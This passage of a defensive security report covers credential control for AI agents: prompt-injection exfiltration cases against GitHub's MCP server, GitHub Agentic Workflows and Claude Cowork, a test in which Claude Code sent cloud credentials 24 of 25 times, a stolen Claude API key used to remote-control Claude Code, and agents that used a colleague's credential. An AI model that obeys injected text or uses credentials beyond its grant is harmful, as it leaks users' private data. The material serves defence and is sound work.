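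Lockdown mode was later found to have its own confused deputy flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) reports that, on servers shared by several users, lockdown mode ran its checks for every later user with the first user's credentials.

A similar attack worked in July 2026 on Agentic Workflows, GitHub's newer product for running agents inside GitHub Actions. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security tested a workflow that answered issues and could read the organisation's other repositories. After reading a crafted public issue, the agent posted a private repository's README file in a public comment. Posting comments was part of the workflow's job, so a rule that only restricts types of action would have allowed this comment.

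In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) announced future rules based on whether data is public or private. An operator can test for such a rule by putting a harmless marked file in a private repository and asking the agent to quote it in a public comment.

### The Claude Cowork demonstration

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of sites. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork.

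In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file with hidden instructions, which included an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork used the key to upload a loan estimate to Anthropic's file service, and the attacker then opened it from that account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but in a separate test it also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records.

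The permitted sites included `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without it. The attacker's key was also genuine, but it belonged to the wrong account, and the network filter didn't check which account a key belonged to.

Anthropic had known about this route since October. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that it worked in the code tool of Claude's chat product. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that closing it had been a mistake. Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

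Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork does much the same. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only requests with the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

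| | GitHub MCP | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Permitted | Permitted |
| Credential | Genuine, and the user's own | Genuine, but the attacker's |
| What was wrong | Private text went into a public pull request | The file went to the attacker's account |
| What a gateway had to check | What the session had already read | Whose account the credential belonged to |

### Narrow scopes

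The easiest control to apply is a token with fewer permissions. A token limited to the public game repository would have stopped the GitHub MCP attack when the agent tried to read a private repository. An operator can also issue separate tokens for reading and writing, and give only the read token to an agent that just answers questions.

GitHub's MCP server also lets an operator load individual tools. An agent that needs only two tools can have just those two, without the 27 others in their groups. This is useful but weaker than narrowing the token, because an agent that can run commands and read its token can call GitHub directly and ignore the list of tools.

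Services differ in how finely they divide permissions. Hartman gives the example of the messaging service Slack, where a broker's policy might allow reading and writing in general or only writing to one channel. If the service offers only the broad permission, the gateway has to enforce the narrow one.

### Rules on host, method and path

A gateway can refuse every request except those with an approved combination of host, method and path. The host is the site's name, the method is the type of request (such as `GET` for reading or `POST` for sending), and the path is the rest of the address up to any question mark.

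Anthropic concluded from the Cowork attack that permitting a domain permits every function on it. Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` to call the model, but the domain also accepts file uploads. A rule that permitted only the path for model calls would have blocked the upload in the attack.

Path rules have two common weaknesses. Some addresses can be written in several ways, for example with encoded characters, so the gateway should convert each path to a standard form before comparing it. Anthropic found a similar problem with files, where a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. Some services, such as GitHub's GraphQL interface, also accept many actions at a single address and read the action from the request body, so the gateway has to inspect those bodies or block the address.

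The gateway can apply path rules only to traffic it can read. If it forwards an encrypted connection without decrypting it, it can usually see the host but not the method or path.

### An expected account for each destination

For every permitted destination, the operator should record which account the agent is supposed to use. A forwarding broker can enforce this by removing any credential the agent supplies and adding the company's own. With such a broker, the Cowork upload would have gone to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

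The broker has to check every place where the service accepts a credential. If it replaces only the authorization header, an attacker's key might still work in another header or in the URL. Refusing a request that contains an unexpected credential is safer than trying to correct it, and also alerts the operator.

Anthropic's proxy covers Anthropic's own service. According to Pluto Security, Cowork's permitted sites on company plans also include GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm, where an attacker can open an account too. An assessor can create a second account on each permitted site and check that attempts to upload a harmless file from the agent's environment with that account's key fail.

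An agent using the correct credential can still send data to the wrong account. For example, the company's own GitHub token can normally post a comment on a stranger's public repository. The gateway therefore also needs the path rule to limit the token to the company's repositories.

### Separating reading from publishing

An agent that reads text from strangers should not be able to publish anything important. The issue reader and the release publisher are already separate agents, but the separation fails if the reader passes free text to the publisher, because an instruction in a bug report can survive in a summary of that report.

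Anthropic warns about agents that trust another agent's output more than raw text from a tool because that output came from "us". A safer handover uses fixed fields. For example, the agent that reads issues could pass on only a report number, a category from a list of ten and a severity from 1 to 5. An attacker can make that agent choose the wrong category, but can't fit an instruction into any of the fields.

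In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, which another component holds until the agent has finished. That component then checks the type and number of changes, removes secrets and unwanted links, and makes the changes that pass. An operator can, for example, allow at most three pull requests per run.

The product can also filter what an agent reads. GitHub sorts content into levels of trust:

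| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes that are already part of the main code, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from the owner, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | Everything, except content from blocked users |

The operator chooses a minimum level. The release publisher can use `merged`, but the issue reader needs `none` because anyone may report a bug. GitHub advises operators who choose `none` to make sure nobody applies the agent's output without review.

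These levels depend on where text is and who posted it, so copying text can raise its trust level. If the issue reader copies a stranger's words into a private repository, the copy counts as `approved`. Operators who use the filter should keep such copies out of repositories that more powerful agents read.

### Human approval

Some actions are too harmful to leave to rules alone. Hartman divides requests into three tiers:

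| Tier | Requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, permitted in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic |
| 2 | Moderate risk or unusual for this agent | A person answers a notification; no answer within five minutes, by default, means refusal |
| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves with a passkey or security key |

The request should go to the person or team responsible for the agent, because they know what it normally does. A compromised agent may try to make a dangerous request look routine enough for Tier 1, so the operator should assign tiers based on the action itself, never on the agent's description of it.

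In Hartman's design, each request includes a justification written by the agent. Hartman forbids the automatic policy check from using it and concludes that a deceptive justification poses no remaining risk. But in Tier 2, the human approver sees the same text and may believe it. The approval screen should instead show facts that the gateway has established, such as the destination, the account and the exact content.

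People also pay less attention to permission prompts as the number of prompts grows, as Anthropic found with Claude Code users. Its records showed that users approved about 93% of the prompts, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, the agent's program asked for confirmation of every tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

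The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks the network by default and lets the agent write only in its own workspace, and approval prompts fell by 84%. Hartman also suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, forcing a pause after several approvals in a row, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to see whether the approver notices. But if tests are much more common than attacks, approvers may learn to assume that anything suspicious is a test.

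Even an attentive approver can be deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. An employee who believes the task is genuine would probably approve it too. Anthropic concluded that only network limits, together with keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have stopped the theft.

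### Sample rules for two agents

The following rules combine these controls. The format is invented, and `example` is the company's account name.

```
agent: issue-reader
session: one bug report
default: refuse
allow:
  - GET  api.code.example/repos/example/app/issues/{report}
      account: example-issue-bot
  - POST api.code.example/repos/example/app/issues/{report}/comments
      account: example-issue-bot
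      limit: 1 comment, 1,500 characters, no links
      approval: tier 1
  - POST api.model.example/v1/messages
      account: example

agent: release-publisher
session: one release
default: refuse
allow:
  - GET  api.code.example/repos/example/app/*
      account: example-release-bot
      content: merged only
  - POST registry.example/packages/app/versions
      account: example
      file: hash must match the build server's record
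      limit: 1 per day
      approval: tier 3, for this hash only
  - POST api.model.example/v1/messages
      account: example
```

The program that starts the session fills in `{report}`, so the model can't choose a different bug report. The issue reader has no access to private repositories, so it can't repeat the GitHub MCP attack. Neither agent can upload files to the model provider, because the rules permit only the path for model calls. If an injected instruction makes the release publisher submit a different file, its hash won't match the build server's record.

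One harmful request still passes. Suppose a bug report about a login error contains an injected instruction, and the issue reader sends this:

```
POST api.code.example/repos/example/app/issues/412/comments

"You can fix this by turning off certificate checking
in the settings."
```

The agent, host, method, path and account are all correct. The comment is short and contains no links or secrets. But customers who follow its advice will no longer notice if an attacker intercepts their connections. The attacker could have posted the same advice under their own name, but customers are more likely to trust it from the company's account.

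Requiring approval for every comment would catch this only if the approver read carefully, and the issue reader handles 200 reports a day. The company could instead restrict the agent to a list of prepared replies, which would block the comment but make the agent less useful. It could also require approval only for comments that recommend changing a security setting, but a filter for such comments will miss some.

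### Permissions that combine across agents

An attacker who compromises several agents can combine their permissions, which can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Hartman rates this threat as high.

Suppose two of the company's internal agents are a coding agent, which can propose changes but not approve them, and a reviewing agent, which can approve changes but not write them. The company requires one approval for each change, from someone other than its author.

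An attacker files a bug report containing an injected instruction, and the coding agent reads it while fixing the bug. The agent then adds a security flaw and copies a second instruction into a code comment. The reviewing agent reads that comment and approves the change. The flawed code is now `merged`, so the release publisher's rules treat it as trusted, and the build server's hash matches because the server built exactly that code. Only the person who approves the release could still stop it, and the release looks normal to them.

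Private data can leak in a similar way. The summariser can read internal documents but can't post in public. If it writes to a shared folder that the issue reader can access, the issue reader can publish what it finds there. The sample rules prevent this by giving the issue reader no access to any folder the summariser can write to.

Rules about delegation don't help in either case. Sweeney requires an agent that gives another agent a token to pass on fewer permissions than it has. Here, each agent uses its own token for an action its rules permit, and the agents pass each other only text.

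An assessor can look for dangerous combinations as follows:

1. For each agent, list the private data it can read, the text from strangers it reads, and the places where it can publish or change something.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second reads something the first can write. Include shared folders, tickets, code and stored memory.
3. Follow the arrows from each agent that reads strangers' text, and treat all the agents along the way as one agent with all their permissions.
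4. Check whether that combined agent could leak private data or complete an action that is supposed to need two parties.

Many companies will find that most of their agents form a single group. The operator can split this group by removing unnecessary access to shared folders and replacing free text with fixed fields. For code changes, the simplest fix is to require approval from at least one human, no matter how many agents have approved the change.

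Hartman also recommends comparing activity across agents, since a pattern may be suspicious even when each request looks normal. Such a system needs time to learn what is normal, so it gives the least protection when the agents have just been deployed.

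## How to detect a leaked credential and shut it off

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the damage from a stolen token, but the token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. The operator should decide in advance who may revoke each credential and know what will stop working when they do.

### What to do after a suspected leak

Suppose the issue reader has printed its proxy token in a public answer. The operator should take five steps:

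1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the gateway's log, the logs of the services behind it and the agent's transcripts to a place the agents can't write to. Save the bug report and the public answer, then delete the answer. If copying everything will take more than a few minutes, revoke the token first.
2. **Revoke the token.** Stop the agent too, because it may leak the next token in the same way. Then send a harmless request with the old token to confirm that the gateway refuses it.
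3. **Find every use of the token.** Search from the last time the token was certainly safe, which may be long before anyone noticed the leak. Start with actions that outlast the token, such as new keys, new accounts and changed permissions. A thief who has created another key no longer needs the stolen one.
4. **Replace it.** Create a new token for this agent alone. Also replace any other secret that the thief could have read by using the old token.
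5. **Close the path.** Use the transcript to find the text that misled the agent, the tool that read the secret and the channel that carried it out. Block at least one of these before restarting the agent with its new token.

Step 3 is only as reliable as the logs, since an attacker who gets into the gateway may delete the evidence. Hartman requires the broker to write its records to separate storage where it can't change or delete them. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing a record later breaks the chain of hashes. If the broker can't write to the log, it must stop issuing credentials. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also puts the latest hash in every request, so each service has its own evidence of what the log contained.

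### When to revoke last

*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by GitGuardian, recommends that teams "revoke last, never first". The team creates a replacement key, stores it in a vault, switches every program to it and watches for failures. The team revokes the old key only after these steps, then checks that it no longer works.

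GitGuardian recommends this order because teams often delay revocation for fear of breaking something. A security engineer can see that a key works but usually can't tell which services depend on it. The developers who know may receive only an alert with a file path and the type of secret, and put off revoking the key.

Revoking a leaked key only after its replacement works is sensible if the key was found in a private repository with no sign of misuse, but it is dangerous for a token that appeared in a public answer, because a thief can use the token throughout the changeover. If stopping the agent would do serious harm, the operator can use the gateway to immediately remove the token's most dangerous permissions and lower its request limit, then revoke it once the replacement works.

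### What a shared token costs

If all eight agents share the leaked token, revoking it stops all eight. The company can't publish a release or do its internal chores until somebody puts new tokens in every environment. If the replacement is also shared, revoking it after another leak will stop all eight agents again.

A shared token also makes the investigation harder. Suppose eight agents each make 500 requests an hour, and a thief makes 200 requests in the two hours before revocation. If the agents share a token, the log contains 8,200 requests under one identifier. If each agent has its own, the log contains 1,200 requests under the issue reader's identifier, and the operator can compare these with that one agent's transcripts.

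The log doesn't show which of the 8,200 requests to undo. Differences in headers or timing may narrow the list, but, as the attribution calculation showed, they can't distinguish an agent from a thief who imitates it. Undoing every change would destroy the agents' legitimate work, but undoing only the suspicious ones might leave some of the thief's changes in place. Nobody can undo the thief's reading of private data.

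If an agent uses a developer's own credential, revoking it also locks out the developer. Ganesan avoids this by having each service register the agent's key separately and link it to the developer's account.

### How many requests a thief can make

A thief can use a token until it expires or the operator revokes it, whichever happens first. The greatest number of requests is therefore

*N* = *r* × min(*L*, *T*)

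where *r* is the request rate, *L* is the token's remaining life and *T* is the time from theft to revocation. At 10 requests a second, with revocation after two hours, this gives:

| Credential | Time the thief can use it | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | 2 hours | 72,000 |
| One-hour token, newly issued | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| Five-minute token, newly issued | 5 minutes | 3,000 |

If the operator could revoke each credential within a minute, a thief could send 600 requests with any of the three. *T* includes the time the operator takes to notice a theft, so short credential lifetimes help most when the operator is slow to notice.

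Short-lived tokens provide no benefit if an injected agent keeps sending the thief new ones. If the agent does this for two hours, the thief can make 72,000 requests with five-minute tokens, as many as with a static key.

A gateway can also reduce *r*. A limit of one request a second would cut every figure in the table by 90%, but even one request with the release publisher's token is too many.

### Why revocation may take effect late

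Services often remember, or cache, the result of checking a token to avoid repeating the check on every request. Suppose a gateway caches each result for five minutes and checked the stolen token just before the operator revoked it. The thief can keep using the token for almost five minutes, long enough to send about 3,000 requests at the rate above.

Revocation can take longer to work for tokens with signed contents. A gateway can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it may accept a revoked token until the token expires. To prevent this, the operator has to give the gateway a list of revoked tokens or make it check with the issuer that a token is still valid. If the gateway runs on several machines, a network fault can also leave one of them without the latest list.

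Hartman rates late revocation as a high threat. If an agent presents a short-lived token directly to a service that caches its decisions, Hartman concludes, there will always be some delay between revoking the token and the service rejecting it. The draft's main remedy is to make tokens expire very quickly. For services that don't revoke access reliably, Hartman recommends forwarding requests through the broker, which can refuse them itself.

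An operator can measure the revocation delay with a test token. The operator uses the token once so that the service caches the result, revokes the token, and then repeats a harmless request every second until the service refuses it. Each gateway machine and each outside service needs its own test, and *T* should include the longest delay.

### The Nx compromise

In the 2025 attack on Nx, malware stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, encoded them twice, and posted them in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, according to GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak*.

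*Malicious nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports that most of the leaked secrets were GitHub OAuth keys and personal access tokens. These are normally bearer credentials, so the attackers didn't need to go back to the developers' machines. More than 1,100 of the stolen credentials remained valid, and the attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public. Those repositories exposed another 82,901 secrets, about 35 for every credential originally stolen.

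This is why step 4 includes secrets the thief could have read. A developer who replaced only the credentials stolen from their laptop might have left a working database password in one of the newly public repositories.

Wiz's *s1ngularity* warns that the repositories holding the stolen data no longer appeared in GitHub's search after GitHub disabled them, so an empty search result didn't mean that a developer was safe. Wiz recommends checking GitHub's audit logs for unusual activity, replacing every token and key that may have leaked, and removing the lines that the malware added to shell startup files.

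### Four ways to detect a leak

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy credentials | Use of a credential that nobody should use | A thief who takes only real credentials |
| Comparing the gateway's log with the service's | Use of an upstream key outside the gateway | Use of a stolen proxy token through the gateway |
| Unusual origin or volume | A thief who behaves unlike the agent | A thief who imitates the agent or works through it |
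| Reading a model's activations | A model that is likely to reveal a credential in its answer | Credentials passed in tool calls |

### Decoy credentials

A decoy is a fake credential that looks real and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Decoys stay in place during normal work, unlike the fake keys in the earlier audit, which show where a secret can go during a test. If the operator puts a different decoy in each agent's environment, the alarm also shows which environment leaked.

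In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), who works at the security company Dragos, looked for leaks at AI providers by putting decoys in about two million prompts, and found three breached providers. Some decoys were cloud keys for an empty account, and others were SSH passwords or unique web addresses. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each decoy went to one provider in one prompt, so when someone used a decoy, Moore could tell which provider had received it.

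An operator whose agent has printed a real key should replace it even if the company's own systems show no sign of theft. The model's provider has probably received the key too, and the providers apparently didn't know about their breaches.

Decoys detect only thieves who touch them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, estimate the chance of detection when an attacker can't tell real credentials from decoys and takes one at random:

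P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the model can see, *k* is the number of decoys and *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detecting a leak is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%. Reaching 95% would take 48 decoys.

A better approach is to remove the real credentials from the model's context, which makes *m* zero. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype does this by keeping them in a separate store for the tools. The formula fails if the attacker knows which credential is real. For example, an injected instruction that specifies `GATEWAY_TOKEN` will miss a decoy stored under any other name.

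A decoy credential can set off an alarm even when there is no thief. An agent whose own credential has stopped working may try a decoy it finds, much as some agents in Lim and Neo's study used a colleague's GitHub credential. Hartman recommends ending the session after any use of a decoy, which is reasonable whether or not there is a thief.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the service's

The log comparison that reveals a bypassed broker also reveals a stolen upstream key. If the package registry recorded 31 releases in a month and the gateway forwarded 30, somebody probably published one with a copy of the key. Matching individual requests is more reliable than comparing totals, because the totals can be equal when the registry's log omits a failed request and the gateway's log omits one made with the stolen key.

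This method works only if the service gives its customers detailed logs. Some services record changes but not reads, and others deliver their logs hours later, which increases *T*.

Comparing the two logs does not reveal the use of a stolen proxy token, because the gateway forwards the thief's request as usual and both logs record it. To detect the theft, the operator has to search the agents' transcripts, as in the earlier investigation of a disputed request.

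### Unusual origin or volume

An operator can set an alarm for requests that come from a new network address, at an unusual hour or in unusual numbers. Such an alarm might have caught the later stage of the Nx attack, since few developers suddenly make many private repositories public. It would be much less useful against the attack in Darktrace's *Living off the AI*.

In a laboratory demonstration from November 2026, researchers used a stolen key for Anthropic's Claude platform to control Claude Code remotely inside a simulated company network. The attacker's instructions and the agent's results passed through a storage feature of the platform. The agent also uploaded a 1-gigabyte file from the network to Anthropic's servers.

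All of this traffic went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Claude Code already contacts whenever it calls the model. Zorz (2026), in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, reports that the traffic therefore looked like a coding agent doing its job. The attacker presumably used the key to send instructions from another machine, but those requests wouldn't pass through the victim's network or gateway.

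The attacker first had to compromise a developer's machine, where the user's tools had left the key. The attack didn't rely on a flaw in Anthropic's platform. Darktrace, which sells software that detects unusual behaviour, had not seen the technique in a real attack.

A limit on upload size might have caught the large file but not the short written instructions. Restricting what the key can reach is more promising. According to Zorz, an ordinary API key could reach the storage feature that carried the instructions, but OAuth credentials could not. A gateway that reads the agent's traffic could also allow only the path for model calls, as in the sample rules for the issue reader.

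Revoking the key would cut off this route, but the attacker's software would still be on the developer's machine. The operator has to clean or rebuild the machine before putting a new key on it.

### Reading a model's activations

The other three methods usually raise an alarm after a secret has leaked. Chauhan and Revankar tested whether an operator could detect a leak before the model produces any output. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise when a prompt is leading the model to reveal a credential. The probe's input is the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

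The tests used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained credentials, and the detector worked as follows:

1. It read the activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt. The activations at the credential itself would be no use, because in these models later text can't affect them.
2. It measured how far the activations were from those for 500 harmless prompts.
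3. The probe turned these distances into a score, and a high score stopped the answer.

The main advantage is that encoding the secret doesn't hide it from the probe. Encoding defeated GitHub's scanner in the Copilot attack, but the probe runs before the model writes anything. The researchers compared it with detectors that read the finished answer, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen-2.5:

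| Detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact secret | 0.73 | 8% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 18% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

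The probe detected at least 98% of attacks in the first test, based on its F1 score of 0.990, but 88% on a separate mixture of public attack benchmarks, with the same rate of false alarms. The lower figure is probably the better estimate for new attacks, though both come from controlled tests in which the researchers knew where the credentials were.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a probe detects 88% of attacks but also flags 1.5% of harmless prompts, only about one alarm in 18 will be a real attack. An operator could have the program block the answer and try again, but having a person investigate every alarm would waste a lot of time.

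Chauhan and Revankar combined the probe with decoys and a third detector, which adds up small leaks over a conversation. Together, the three detected 94% of the benchmark attacks, with 1.8% false alarms. Without the probe, the other two detected 71%, with 0.8% false alarms.

The third detector looks for attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, it detected 90% of the attacks, compared with 6% for decoys alone. It missed some attacks that finished early, and an attacker could reset the detector's running total by starting a new conversation.

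The study excludes credentials passed in tool calls, an omission the researchers call "a severe structural blind spot". Many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls, and the earlier attacks on Copilot and Claude Code depended on them. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking each tool call for decoys and gradual leaks before the program runs it, but they didn't test this.

The study also excludes a malicious model provider, a compromised program around the model, and leaks through external side channels. The probe needs direct access to the model's activations, which companies don't have when they call a closed model through an API. The researchers didn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

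The test setup also assumes that the credential is already in the model's context. But an injected instruction can make an agent run a command that reads a key from a file and sends it out without printing it. The key then never enters the context, so the probe would have to recognise the attack from the instruction alone, which the study didn't test.
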